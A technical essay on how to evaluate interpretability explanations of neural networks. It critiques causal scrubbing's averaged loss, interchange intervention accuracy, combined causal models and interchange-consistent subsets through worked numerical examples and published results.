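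Cancellation is therefore almost impossible for a network that makes almost no errors. Redwood Research tested explanations of a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced and has a loss of only 0.0003. The most detailed explanation recovered 72% of the loss and left a loss of 1.22. The mean absolute change in loss must be within 0.0003 of 1.22, so nearly all of the change is an increase in loss and the average hides almost no cancellation.

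Scheurer and colleagues also found that causal scrubbing worked well on a model without errors. Their model added four digits in a fixed order, and they tested 24 explanations, one for each possible order. Swapping the first two digits, which doesn't affect the computation, left the loss unchanged. Other swaps raised the loss, and it rose further as the explanation got more of the computation wrong. If the list model from the earlier example had not added 2 to its sums, its wrong explanation would have raised the loss from 0 to 1 and recovered only about 83% of the loss.

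Language models leave much more room for better predictions to offset worse ones, because nobody can predict every next word of ordinary text. Redwood Research also tested explanations of induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated sequence will continue as it did the first time. The tests used web text on which induction is often but not always helpful. A simple explanation recovered 35% of the loss, and a more elaborate one recovered 86%. Neither percentage measures how much the better predictions of some words made up for worse predictions of others.

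A wrong explanation can recover all of the loss if the model is overconfident. In an invented example, a model gives the repeated word a probability of 90%, and scrubbing lowers this to 60%. If we treat all other words as a single alternative, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 when the word repeats and falls from 2.30 to 0.92 when it does not. If the word repeats in 90% of cases, as the model's probability implies, the average loss rises by 0.23. But if it repeats in only about 77% of cases, the average loss stays the same. The explanation then recovers 100% of the loss, even though scrubbing has lowered the model's confidence in the repeated word on every input.

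The 0.23 is also the KL divergence between the original and the scrubbed predictions. The average rise in loss always equals the average KL divergence when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies for every input and the explanation doesn't use the correct answers. Since the KL divergence is positive whenever the predictions differ, the changes in loss can't cancel completely under these conditions. A high loss is therefore not enough for complete cancellation. Either the model's probabilities must be wrong, or the explanation must use the correct answers, as in the hash game. Scheurer and colleagues similarly recommend caution with models that generalise poorly on the task.

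### Comparing the two outputs with each other

In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls*, one reader objected to the order of the calculation. The reader would compare the two networks' outputs on each input and then average the results, instead of comparing two average losses. Two networks can be equally far from the labels and still give quite different outputs, but the distance between their outputs is greater than zero on any input where they differ.

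A reader of Redwood Research's appendix had made much the same point using the example of a network that has learned to output sin(x) and is tested on a subset of the data where every label is 0. If scrubbing turned its output into cos(x), the mean squared error would still be 0.5 over a full cycle. The explanation would therefore recover all of the loss, even though the mean squared difference between the two outputs is 1.

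One of the method's authors replied that causal scrubbing works with any measured quantity, so someone asking why the network follows sin(x) should measure its distance from sin(x) rather than from labels unrelated to that question. The reader answered that with a real network nobody would know in advance that it computes a sine. That is true, but the original network's own output can replace the sine. The original network's distance from its own output is zero, so the scrubbed network cannot do better and cancellation cannot occur.

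Comparing outputs also detects changes that the mean absolute change in loss misses. Suppose scrubbing moved the list model's output from 2 above the correct sum to 2 below it on every input. The loss would still be 2 each time, so the mean absolute change in loss would be zero, even though every output had changed by 4.

Scheurer and colleagues agreed that the KL divergence would improve on most metrics, but thought cancellation could still happen because averaging causes it, whatever the metric. The reader seems to be right that the KL divergence prevents cancellation, since it is never negative and its average is therefore zero only if it is zero on every input. As with IIA, though, the average does not show whether the differences are spread evenly or concentrated on a few inputs.

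Recent work on circuits often compares outputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines faithfulness as the KL divergence between the full model's prediction and the circuit's, and reports the circuit's accuracy as a separate measure. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on a smaller circuit, shows how differently the two can turn out. It gives median results for 24 runs on each of four tasks:

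| Task | KL divergence between circuit and full model | Accuracy of circuit | Accuracy of original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.048 | 0.978 | 0.996 |
| Induction | 0.081 | 0.951 | 0.965 |
| Docstring | 0.089 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Agreement | 0.254 | 0.777 | 0.764 |

The agreement circuits' predictions are the furthest from those of the model they belong to, yet accuracy alone would make these circuits look the most successful, because only they do better than the original model. *Circuit Condensation* suggests that replacing activations outside the circuit can remove distracting pathways and strengthen the preference for the right answer. The same effect would explain why some circuits recover more than 100% of the gap between the scores of two competing answers. This is probably the closest result here to cancellation in trained networks, although the evidence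 is indirect. The accuracies in the last column come from the models before their extra training, so the extra training may account for some of the improvement. KL divergences from different tasks are also not strictly comparable.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) checks whether the circuit and the full model give their highest score to the same answer from a fixed set of candidates, which is easier to interpret than a divergence. It does this separately for prompts the model answers correctly and prompts it answers wrongly. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 prompts correctly. A circuit that corrected all 20 errors and made 20 new ones would also be 80% accurate, but it would agree with the model on 75% of the prompts the model gets right and on none of the others. If the circuit is supposed to show how the model works, it should reproduce the model's mistakes too.

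Per-input scores can also mislead when they are percentages. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring a circuit on many samples. One divides the total behaviour that the circuit reproduces by the total for the full model, and the other calculates a ratio for each sample and averages the ratios. If the full model's behaviour measures 10 on one sample and 0.1 on another, and the circuit gives 9 and 0.6, the totals give a ratio of 95%, while the separate ratios are 90% and 600%. The paper found that the samples with very poor ratios were often those on which the full model barely showed the behaviour, and it attributes their scores to the metric, not to major defects in the circuit. Neither method prevents errors from cancelling out. If the circuit gives 5 and 15 where the full model gives 10 and 10, both methods give 100%. For examining individual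 inputs, the difference between the circuit's result and the full model's is a better measure than a percentage.

### The case for expected loss

Redwood Research chose the average to avoid having to explain noise. One commenter calls this choice controversial even among the method's authors. Its defenders argue that an explanation is often meant to answer a question about an average, such as why a model does well on its validation set. The explanation then doesn't need to cover changes on individual inputs that leave the average the same.

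Redwood Research works through an example with superposition, where a network stores two variables in one neuron. The network has to compute a·x1² + b·x2², and its neuron computes (c·x1 + d·x2)² + e. Multiplying out the square gives

c²·x1² + d²·x2² + 2cd·x1·x2 + e.

The term 2cd·x1·x2 is interference, an error that arises because the network has only one neuron. According to the explanation, the other terms account for the performance and the interference carries no useful information. Scrubbing therefore replaces the interference with its value on another, randomly chosen input.

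For example, suppose a, b, c and d are 1 and e is 0. Each variable is 0 on nine inputs out of ten and otherwise +1 or −1, independently of the other. Interference occurs only on the 1% of inputs where both variables are nonzero. The output is wrong by 2 on those inputs, so the squared error is 4 and the average loss over all inputs is 0.04. This is still better than using only x1 and replacing the contribution of x2 with its average, which would give a loss of 0.09.

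After scrubbing, interference still occurs in 1% of runs, so the average loss is still 0.04 and the explanation recovers 100% of the loss. But the errors now fall on random inputs. On the inputs that cause interference in the original network, the average loss drops from 4 to 0.04, and on all the others it rises from 0 to 0.04. The mean absolute change is 0.079, and the maximum possible is 0.08. The explanation correctly describes how the network gets its answers, but it would score almost as badly as possible on the measure that exposed the wrong explanation of the list model.

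One of the method's authors gives two further arguments for the average. The first is that loss is meaningful in its own right, whereas people rarely care about the distance between two sets of outputs. The second is that a wrong explanation can also match the network's outputs. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), an explanation with a single sin(x) gives the same output on every input but leaves out two of the three components. The author expects that comparing outputs would let fewer wrong explanations through, but would not stop all of them.

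The superposition example depends on the error being unstructured, as Redwood Research says. If another part of the network reduced the damage done by interference, the explanation would have to describe that part to get the loss right. Someone could also abuse the freedom the example allows by writing the interference as two equal halves and letting scrubbing draw each half from a different input. The halves would then rarely occur together, and the average loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. The scrubbed network would look better than the real one, so the explanation could leave out something useful elsewhere without a drop in its score.

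### What is the explanation for?

The reader who wanted to compare outputs rejected the argument about noise. If someone claims that part of a network computes one function and it computes that function plus something else, the claim is wrong and the score should reflect that. Otherwise people could propose spurious explanations and dismiss whatever did not fit as noise. The reader also disputed that such noise is harmless. A rule that hardly helps on the present data may be essential on other data, and leftover memorisation that does no harm on average now may ruin the results elsewhere. A very general solution may contain many checks for exceptional cases. An explanation that leaves them out because they hardly affect the loss on a narrow dataset will make the network look much less general than it is.

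Defenders of the average, like their critics, appeal to new data. They want to know why a model does well on the validation set partly so they can predict whether it will do well elsewhere. The list model clearly shows that the average loss can fail to help with that prediction. Suppose the last number in new lists is −50 or +50. A network that ignored the last number but kept the offset of 2 would have an average error of 50, while the real network would still have an error of 2. Both have an average error of 2 on the original data, so the average loss gives no reason to predict one error rather than the other on the new lists.

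The average loss in the superposition example is low because the two variables rarely differ from 0 together. If they do so on half of the new inputs, instead of 1%, the average loss rises from 0.04 to 2. A researcher could have predicted this from the written formula only if they had kept the interference term instead of dismissing it as noise. Explaining the average on one dataset doesn't require knowing which inputs the errors fall on, but predicting it for a different mix of inputs usually does.

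The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. If the question is only why the average loss on a fixed dataset is low, recovering 100% through cancellation is arithmetically correct, but it is still weak evidence for the explanation, since the list example shows that a false one can do the same. If the explanation has to predict behaviour on particular inputs or on new data, it is better to compare outputs. Some deviations will then be harmless noise, and the researcher has to examine them to find out which. In the list example, the original loss is 2 on every input, so the changes cannot come from moving existing errors between inputs, and they follow the last number exactly. In the superposition example, the network's existing errors only move to other inputs.

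Redwood Research regards every explanation as open to being overturned by further arguments. To catch false explanations that pass the test, it proposes letting an adversary add details to an explanation, so that scrubbing has to preserve more of the network's structure, and checking whether the score changes much. This would work for XOR. If the adversary forbids replacements for inputs whose second bit is 1, those inputs keep their loss of 1 while the others rise to 0.5, and the average moves from 0.5 to 0.75. The method would fail on the list model because, whatever condition the adversary adds, the last numbers swapped in within each group of interchangeable inputs occur in the same proportions as the ones they replace. Increases and decreases therefore cancel within each group, and the average stays at 2. An adversary would succeed on the list model if it could choose the worst permitted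 swap instead of adding conditions.

The people who developed the method have not become more confident about interpreting its scores. Buck Shlegeris, one of them, wrote in a later review of Redwood Research's post that he still considered the metric the most reasonable one by a large margin. But he doubted that anyone could produce very faithful explanations of networks beyond toy models, and recommended judging techniques by how well they perform on practical tasks. In another comment, one of the researchers regretted having thought that the percentages were easy to interpret. The researcher suggested using the score to search for explanations but judging the results by whether they help with something else, such as constructing inputs on which the model fails. The false explanation of the list model would soon fail at a task like that, because it implies that changing the last number can't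 alter the output, when changing it from −1 to +1 raises the output by 2.

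## What happens when several partial explanations fit the same layer of a trained network?

We could tell that explanations A and B were both wrong because we knew that the site in the three-bit network held b. Nobody has that knowledge about a trained network, and several explanations may each pass many of their tests at the same layer. Pîslar and colleagues found this in a GPT-2 small model they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The model solves the task perfectly, but no explanation of the order in which it adds the numbers was fully accurate in the middle layers. They therefore let different inputs have different explanations.

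### Seven candidates for each layer

Each candidate explanation has a single intermediate variable, which holds one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. The table gives each explanation's prediction for one swap, with 1 + 3 + 5 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source. The last column gives a baseline, which one can calculate by counting pairs. It is the IIA of an idle site, a part of the network with no influence on the output.

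| Variable | Predicted output after the swap | IIA of an idle site |
|---|---|---|
| X | 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 | 10% |
| Y | 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 | 10% |
| Z | 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 | 10% |
| X + Y | 9 + 5 = 14 | 6.7% |
| Y + Z | 1 + 11 = 12 | 6.7% |
| X + Z | 10 + 3 = 13 | 6.7% |
| X + Y + Z | 15 | 5.5% |

Pîslar and colleagues used DAS to look for each variable in the output of each of the model's 12 layers. The prompt has six tokens (three numbers, two plus signs and an equals sign), and GPT-2 small keeps 768 activations for each, so a layer's output consists of 4,608 numbers. Within these, DAS searched for a subspace of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions, and trained each alignment on 256,000 examples. The three sizes gave similar results. With 256 dimensions, the pattern by layer was as follows:

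- Up to layer 4, the explanations with X, Y and Z as the variable all have high IIA. The model has not added anything yet.
- From layer 5, there is a gradual transition in which every explanation except the total is only partly accurate. X + Y and Z do best. Among the partial sums, X + Y is ahead of Y + Z and X + Z.
- At layer 11, only the total still works.

Pîslar and colleagues think X + Y leads because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. When it reaches Y, it can use X but not Z, which comes later.

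The two leading explanations in the middle layers, X + Y and Z, are compatible, just as X and Z are in the early layers. But X and X + Y conflict, because once the model has merged X into a sum, we should no longer be able to replace X alone.

### Why the total is always right

The explanation that a layer holds the total has an IIA of 100% at every layer, including the first ones, where no addition has taken place. It predicts that the model will give the source's answer after a swap. The model must do so if the swap copies everything in the layer that the answer depends on, because the rest of the network then has only the source to work with. This is true whether the copied part contains a finished total or three separate numbers.

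Pîslar and colleagues therefore call this the trivial model. It leaves the network a black box, although its success shows that 256 of the 4,608 dimensions can carry all the input's influence on the output.

The same reasoning weakens the evidence for the partial sums. Suppose a layer holds X and Y in separate subspaces. Copying both from the source in the example gives 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, which is what the X + Y explanation predicts, even though the layer hasn't added them. A high IIA for X + Y is evidence of addition only if swaps of X alone and Y alone no longer work.

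### Dividing the inputs among explanations

A combined causal model keeps the intermediate variables of all its member explanations and divides the inputs into groups, one for each member. On an input from a given group, that member's variables take their usual values and all the others are set to null. Pîslar and colleagues illustrate this definition with a model that adds X and Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y and Z first when X is 4, 5 or 6, and otherwise computes the total directly. They don't claim that GPT-2 works this way.

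Inputs in the total's group count as unexplained. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of all other inputs the strength of the combined model; coverage is a plainer word for it. In the example it is 60%. One can always reach an IIA of 100% by assigning every input to the total, but then coverage is zero. At the other extreme, one can assign every input to X + Y, which gives full coverage and whatever IIA that explanation has. The method looks for the best coverage at a chosen level of IIA:

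1. For each explanation, run every pair of inputs in both directions. With 1,000 inputs this takes 999,000 swaps. A pair scores 1 if both swaps come out as predicted, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. Choose a minimum IIA. Pîslar and colleagues used 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%.
3. For each explanation, rank the inputs by how well they do with all the others. Add them to a group in that order, as long as the average score of the pairs within the group stays at or above the minimum.
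4. Let the explanation with the largest group keep it. Remove those inputs and repeat step 3 with the remaining ones.
5. When no explanation can take any more inputs, assign the rest to the total.

The method keeps the subspace that DAS found for each explanation on the full set of inputs. It trains no new alignments, so the search can't fit a new subspace to each group.

An earlier paper, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), evaluated an explanation by finding the largest set of inputs on which it held without exception. Pîslar and colleagues found this too rigid, because a single failed swap counts as a total failure. Their minimum IIA allows some failures, and another explanation may still cover the inputs that the first can't.

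The procedure first keeps the largest group that any single explanation can get, and later steps only add to it. A combined model therefore can't have lower coverage than its best member at the same minimum IIA, so a gain in coverage is informative only if it is larger than we would expect anyway.

The procedure also scores only swaps whose base and source are in the same group. A swap between groups has no clear prediction because the variable that the base needs is null on the source. In the example with three ranges of X, 66% of all pairs are between groups. An IIA of 95% for a combined model is therefore not comparable with an IIA of 95% over all pairs.

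### Results for sums and for logic

For the sums, Pîslar and colleagues analysed layer 7, in the middle of the transition. When the minimum IIA was between 90% and 100%, combining the X or Y explanation with X + Y gave higher coverage than any of them alone. So did combining Z with Y + Z or with X + Z, and combining all the explanations gave the highest coverage. At a minimum of 80%, combined and single explanations had about the same coverage.

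The second task was to evaluate logical expressions of the form op1(op2(X) B op3(Y)), where X and Y are true or false, B is AND or OR, and each of the three operations either negates what follows or leaves it unchanged. This makes 64 possible inputs. GPT-2 small again learned the task perfectly. There are two natural ways to solve the task. The model could work out the inner expression and then apply op1, or it could use De Morgan's laws to move the outer negation inwards, so that NOT (NOT X AND Y) becomes X OR NOT Y.

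Pîslar and colleagues wrote a one-variable explanation for each quantity that appears in either method. Besides X and op2, three of them matter here. X′ is op2(X), the left side of the inner expression. V is op1(op2(X)), the left side after the outer operation has moved inwards. The final answer serves as the trivial model. They chose layer 10, where the explanations' scores begin to diverge.

The next table gives coverage at an IIA of 100%. The last column gives the coverage that the same procedure would find at an idle site, and is not from the paper.

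| Explanations | Coverage reported | Coverage at an idle site |
|---|---|---|
| X, op2 or X′ alone | 50% or less | 50% |
| X or op2, combined with X′ | 75% | 75% |
| op2 combined with V | 88% | 75% |

An idle site does this well because many swaps should not change the answer. On 32 of the 64 inputs, the right side of the expression determines the result, since anything AND false is false and anything OR true is true. The X explanation predicts that copying X will have no effect on these inputs. Copying never has an effect at an idle site, so all these swaps succeed and X covers 50% of the inputs. Of the other 32 inputs, 16 share the same value of X′. Swaps among them should not change the answer either, so X′ can cover these inputs, which brings coverage to 75%.

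Layer 10 isn't idle, because every explanation covered all 64 inputs at a minimum IIA of 80%, whereas at an idle site, one that does nothing, X, op2, X′ and V would each score about 75% over all pairs. But an idle site would also produce the rise from 50% to 75%, so that rise is no evidence that the network handles two groups of inputs differently. The 88% for op2 and V is harder to dismiss because it amounts to 56 inputs, 8 more than an idle site would allow.

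The sums are a better test in this respect. At an idle site, X alone would cover 10% of the inputs at an IIA of 100%, and X combined with X + Y would cover 19%.

### Does GPT-2 switch between computational states?

Pîslar and colleagues interpret their combined models as showing that the network is in different computational states for different inputs. At layer 7, the network might already have added X and Y for some inputs but still hold them separately for others. This would explain why several explanations are partly right at the same layer. But a combined model can fit well even if the network does the same thing on every input.

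For example, suppose we explain the three-bit network by using explanation A for the four bases with c = 1, and B for the two remaining bases with a = 1. All 48 swaps into these six bases come out as predicted, so the patchwork has an IIA of 100% and leaves only two of the eight bases unexplained. Yet the site holds b on all eight inputs, and the network doesn't switch between mechanisms. The patchwork succeeds because the network outputs 1 for any base with c = 1 or a = 1, whatever we copy into the site, and the explanation we chose for that base predicts this.

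Scoring only the swaps within groups makes it even easier for wrong explanations to score perfectly. We can then use A for inputs with a = 0 and B for inputs with a = 1. A fails only if a differs between base and source, and B fails only if the base has a = 0, so neither fails within its own group. Together, these two wrong explanations cover every input with an IIA of 100%, the same as the correct explanation that the site holds b. Only swaps between the two groups could distinguish the pair from the correct explanation. If A had to predict the swaps from B's group into its own, it would be wrong on 4 out of 16.

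In the sums task, a patchwork could also come from slightly inaccurate alignments. Suppose a network holds X and Y separately on every input. DAS finds a subspace for each, but copying a subspace moves the output only 89% as far as it should, and the network then rounds the output to a whole number. If X is 2 in the base and 6 in the source, the output is 0.44 too low and rounding corrects it. If X is 7 in the source instead, the output is 0.55 too low and the answer is wrong. Swaps therefore succeed when the base and source values differ by at most 4, as they do in 70% of pairs.

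At a minimum IIA of 100%, the X explanation can then cover the half of the inputs where X is between 3 and 7. The Y explanation can cover half of the rest, those where Y is between 3 and 7, which raises coverage from 50% to 75%. The network holds both X and Y on every input, but someone might conclude from these groups that it holds X on some inputs and Y on others. The groups only reflect which numbers are close enough together for the error to disappear in rounding.

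Pîslar and colleagues also describe the transition as gradual and say that the model partially represents several quantities in the middle layers. Different inputs could be at different stages, as they assume in their combined model. But the addition could equally be half finished on every input, and then no division of the inputs would describe the layer correctly.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues chose the second kind of description for the way language models answer questions about lists. In their final causal model, the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms all act on each question, instead of each question being assigned to one of them. The causal model adds up their effects on the possible answers, weighted by where the relevant items are in the list. Its next-word probabilities agree with the language model's by 95%, averaged over the dataset, and removing mechanisms showed that all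 three are necessary.

Their experiment also leaves less room for a patchwork, because the swaps separate the three mechanisms and the strengths depend on an input property that is known before the experiment is run. In the work on GPT-2 small, the procedure chooses the groups afterwards, based on which swaps succeeded.

Inputs can also divide into groups because a single explanation lacks a variable. In the network that Li and colleagues trained to compute (o1 AND o2) OR o3, the site they tested as "the final answer" tracked only o3. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether (o1 AND o2) was true. Swaps mostly succeeded within both groups and failed between them. But when (o1 AND o2) is true, the answer is always true, so swaps within that group could not have changed it, and their success is not evidence that the network has two states.

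Li and colleagues took the difference between the groups as a clue to the missing variable. They searched for (o1 AND o2) and found it at another position in the same layer, with nearly perfect IIA. They then repeated the analysis on an earlier and weaker match for this variable, which led them to o1. They ended up with one explanation for all inputs, in which the network first computes (o1 AND o2) and then combines it with o3.

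Pîslar and colleagues do not rule out that something similar is true of their networks. They don't compare their groups with those that an idle site or an inaccurate alignment would produce, test swaps between groups, or give a rule for which inputs belong in which group. They do show that, with the alignments DAS found, no one-variable explanation except the total fits the middle layers on all inputs, and that the explanations succeed on partly different inputs. Different computational states are one possible reason for this.

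The swaps they ran for step 1 would allow a more direct test. If GPT-2 has merged X and Y on the inputs assigned to X + Y, copying X alone or Y alone should fail on those inputs. If it still works, the model also keeps the two numbers separate on those inputs, and they were assigned to X + Y only because its group was larger.

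## How can one find the inputs on which an explanation holds?

Pîslar and colleagues divided the inputs among several explanations. One can also take a single explanation and look for the inputs on which it holds. In 2021, *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* measured an explanation by the size of the largest set of inputs on which it never fails.

### The largest set without a failure

The 2021 experiments used two networks that classify pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". One network was built on BERT, an early language model from Google, and got 88% of new examples right. The other was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, and got only 46% right.

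Each explanation has one variable, which holds the relation between two matching parts of the sentences. In the most successful explanation these parts are the objects, such as "bread" and "stale bread". The network first works out how the objects are related and then uses the result to compare the whole sentences. The researchers measured how widely an explanation holds in four steps:

1. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran the swap for every ordered pair, a million in all.
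2. They drew a graph with the examples as points, and linked two points if the swaps between them came out as predicted in both directions.
3. They looked for the largest group in which every point has a link to every other. Graph theorists call this a clique. It is an interchange-consistent subset, because no swap within it fails.
4. They counted a group only if it contained at least one swap for which the explanation predicts a change of answer.

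For BERT, the explanation about the objects held on 383 of the 1,000 examples, the one about negation held on 214, and the others held on between 55 and 141. No explanation of the LSTM held on more than 25 examples. Each figure is the best result from a search over dozens of places in the network.

The researchers also tried more than twenty variants of the winning explanation, each of which left out one or two of the words in the object phrases or added a word from elsewhere in the sentences. None held on more examples than the original, which *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* counts as further support for the original. But the variant that adds the subject noun of the first sentence held on 372 examples, only 11 fewer than the original. We cannot tell from these sizes whether the two explanations hold on the same examples, so the size of the largest subset can hide a disagreement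 just as IIA can.

The method goes back to *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), which tested BERT on simpler sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "pug" and "dog". According to the explanation, the network stores which of the two words is more general, and reverses its answer if the sentences contain "not". Geiger, Richardson and Potts ran about seven million swaps, one for every ordered pair of 2,678 examples. No practical method is guaranteed to find the largest fully linked group in a graph of this size, so they removed poorly linked examples one at a time until every remaining pair had a link. They found four separate subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples.

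The largest of these covers less than 4% of the data, but it is far too large to be a coincidence. If each pair of n points has a link with probability p, independently of the others, the expected number of fully linked groups of size k is

C(n, k) × p^(k(k−1)/2),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. With p = 1/2, Geiger, Richardson and Potts calculated that the expected number of groups with more than 20 examples is below one in a hundred million. The 98 examples also have something in common. They contain only 13 of the 69 specific words (such as "pug") in the dataset.

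The same formula shows that the measure penalizes even rare failures heavily. If an explanation has an IIA of 99% and its failures are scattered at random, both swaps succeed for about 98% of pairs. Among 1,000 inputs, the largest subset with no failures would then almost certainly have fewer than 250 members. An explanation that is nearly right everywhere would therefore score lower than one that is perfect on 383 inputs and useless on the rest.

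### Where two rivals hold

In the three-bit network, explanations A and B both have an IIA of 87.5%, and we can work out their consistent subsets by hand. Explanation A claims that the site holds (a OR b). Take two inputs (a, b, c) and (a′, b′, c′). Under A, they have no link if a differs from a′ and, in addition, either b′ and c are both 0 or b and c′ are both 0. This rules out 7 of the 28 possible links. Explanation B, with (b OR c) at the site, is the mirror image of A. The largest subsets that include a predicted change of answer are:

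- for A, the inputs 000, 001, 010, 011 and 111, which are all those with a = 0, plus 111;
- for B, the inputs 000, 010, 100, 110 and 111, which are all those with c = 0, plus 111.

Each explanation again holds on five of the eight inputs, but the two subsets share only three. The inputs in each subset also help explain the errors. When a = 0, (a OR b) equals b, which is what the site holds. The three inputs missing from A's subset all have a = 1, so someone who didn't know what the site held could guess that A is wrong to include a.

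Scoring each base separately would have divided the inputs differently. A is correct on every swap into a base with c = 1, and the four inputs with c = 1 also form a consistent subset. But A is correct there only because the output is 1 whatever we copy into the site. The graph has another subset of this kind, containing the four inputs with a = 1 plus the input 011. It is as large as A's subset above, and we exclude it only because every output in it is 1 before and after each swap.

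### Allowing a few failures

Li and colleagues developed the graph into a way of diagnosing explanations with middling scores. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a task and keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the explanation, with DAS or a simpler method. An IIA that is clearly above chance but well short of 100% is a reason to go on.
3. Run every swap among a sample of inputs, build the graph, and search for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs have a link. Remove each group once found and search again. Whatever is left at the end forms a group of its own.
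4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, using either properties that the researchers have labelled or the network's own activations.

The search in step 3 is greedy. It starts from one of the ten inputs with the most links and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the share of linked pairs highest, stopping when any further addition would push that share below 98%. It does this for all ten starting points and keeps the largest group it finds, though a larger one may exist.

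The 98% threshold prevents a few stray failures from breaking up a large group, but it can also admit inputs that do not belong. In a group of 100, one input could fail with all 99 others, because those 99 pairs are exactly 2% of the group's 4,950. In larger groups, about 1% of the members could fail with everyone else. If it matters whether a particular input belongs, it is therefore worth checking that input's own links.

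For an explanation with several variables, two inputs are linked only if the swaps succeed in both directions for every variable. Three variables require six swaps, so if each swap succeeded 90% of the time and failures were independent, only about 53% of pairs would be linked. Li and colleagues mostly test explanations with one variable, and they expect large groups to be harder to find for more complex explanations.

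They first try the method on the GPT-2 small network that computes (o1 AND o2) OR o3, in which the site tested as "the final answer" tracked only o3. Counting cases shows where such a site fails. After a swap, the network would combine the base's (o1 AND o2) with the source's o3, while the explanation predicts the source's answer. The two differ only if

- the source's o3 is false, which has a probability of 1/2; and
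- (o1 AND o2) is true for one input and false for the other, which has a probability of 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/8.

The swap therefore fails with probability 3/16, which gives an IIA of 13/16, or about 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. All the failures occur when the two inputs differ in the value of (o1 AND o2), and half of the swaps between such inputs fail. Dividing the inputs by this value led Li and colleagues to the missing variable.

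### Good at the ends of a list, poor in the middle

The second experiment returns to the positional explanation of how language models answer questions about lists. It repeats a known result, so it is a useful check on the method. The explanation is more successful for early and late positions in the source question than for middle ones. This dip in the middle develops as the list gets longer, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the pattern in nine models from three families.

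In the middle of the list, the copied state still carries information about position, but that information is imprecise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked at the answers that none of their three mechanisms predicted, and found that most came from items close to the predicted position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each concentrate their support on one item. The positional mechanism does so at the ends of the list, but in the middle it spreads its support over many neighbouring items.

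Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2 2B lists of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" The model answered more than 98% of these questions correctly. Li and colleagues then copied the model's whole internal state at the last word of the question, in layer 15, from each of 512 correctly answered prompts into every other. Only 24% of the pairs had a link. The search was not set up to look at positions, but it recovered the U-shape: one group of prompts mostly asked about the first three statements or the last one, and the remaining prompts mostly asked about the six in between.

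The 24% makes the explanation look worse than it is, because two prompts are linked only if the swaps succeed in both directions. For example, suppose that copying always works when the source question is about one of the four outer positions, and works one time in five when it is about one of the six middle positions. If the questions are spread evenly over the list, 52% of all swaps succeed. But both swaps succeed for only 27% of pairs, because a prompt about the middle usually fails as a source even when it works well as a base. The graph can't show this difference between a prompt's results as a source and as a base, and the share of linked pairs is not an IIA.

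Near misses and wild errors also look the same on the graph. The answers from neighbouring items led Gur-Arieh and colleagues to the view that the positional mechanism is blurred rather than absent. The graph alone shows that the explanation fails in the middle of the list, but not how it fails.

### Swaps that predict no change

In the last of the three experiments, Li and colleagues used prompts such as "People in Paris speak" to look for a subspace in Llama-3.1 8B that carries the language spoken in a city and nothing else. They used a version of DAS with two goals. Copying the subspace from one city to another should change the language the model names, without changing its answers about the city's country, continent, coordinates and time zone. The result was poor, with an IIA of 14.3% on new examples, and only about 10% of pairs had a link.

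The search nevertheless found two groups with an IIA of about 98%, one made up almost entirely of English-speaking cities and the other of Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages from the rest rather than representing language in general.

The 98% is weak evidence for this. If both cities are English-speaking, the explanation predicts that the model will still answer "English" after the swap. An idle site would therefore pass every swap between cities that share a language and fail every swap between cities that don't. Its graph would have one fully linked group for each language and no links between groups, which is very close to the reported result.

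Even the low share of linked pairs would fit. If a quarter of the cities were English-speaking and a sixth Spanish-speaking, pairs within these two languages would make up 9% of all pairs. To distinguish a subspace that carries some languages from one that carries almost none, we need to know how often the model names the source city's language after a swap between languages. This cannot happen often, because if the 14.3% and the 10% refer to the same pairs, swaps that succeeded in only one direction make up about 4% of the total.

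The table shows how informative the groups in the three experiments could be. The figures come from counting cases, not from the paper, and assume every swap within a group is equally likely. The last group comes from the second round of the logic task, in which Li and colleagues tested whether an earlier site holds (o1 AND o2).

| Group | Swaps that should change the answer | IIA of an idle site |
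|---|---|---|
| Lists: first three positions and the last | 75% | 25% |
| Cities: one language | none | 100% |
| Logic, final answer: (o1 AND o2) false | 50% | 50% |
| Logic, final answer: (o1 AND o2) true | none | 100% |
| Logic, (o1 AND o2): o1 false | none | 100% |

The result for the group of outer positions is the most convincing, because the group mixes four positions and most swaps within it should change the answer. In the first round of the logic task, the high score on the group where (o1 AND o2) is false is also informative, and shows that the site carries o3. The score on the other group in that round is uninformative because the answer there is always true.

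In the second round, the main group is empty in this sense. When o1 is false, (o1 AND o2) is false too, so no swap within the group should have any effect. When o1 is true and o2 is false, (o1 AND o2) is also false, so swaps between these inputs and the group would succeed if the site had no influence on the output. The group leaves these inputs out, which suggests, as the successes inside the group do not, that the site does influence the output.

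Geiger, Richardson and Potts had already pointed out that a subset with only one value of the variable is no evidence that the network uses the variable. Without a rule against such subsets, an idle site would easily have given a larger subset than the one they found. At least half of the 2,678 examples must share one of the two relations between words, and an idle site would pass all swaps among those. A subset of 98 that contains both relations is therefore much stronger evidence than a uniform subset of 1,339.

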